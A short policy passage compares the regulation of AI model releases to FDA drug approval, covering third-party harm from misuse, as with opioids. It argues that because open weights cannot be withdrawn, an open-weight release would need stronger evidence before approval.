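Most of a drug's benefits and risks fall on the same patient, who can refuse it. People harmed in a cyberattack usually had no say in the AI model's release, which is a reason for a harm weight above 1. Opioid painkillers are a closer parallel to AI models than most drugs are, because some of the pills reach people who have no prescription. In draft guidance from 2019, the FDA said that it considers the harm from such misuse as well as the effects on patients, even when the drug works. It doesn't automatically reject an opioid because some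 people misuse it.

The FDA can also withdraw an approval if later evidence shows that a drug does more harm than good. A developer can similarly close access to a model it runs itself, but it cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them. A regulator that followed the FDA's approach would therefore need stronger evidence before allowing an open-weight release than before allowing any other kind.
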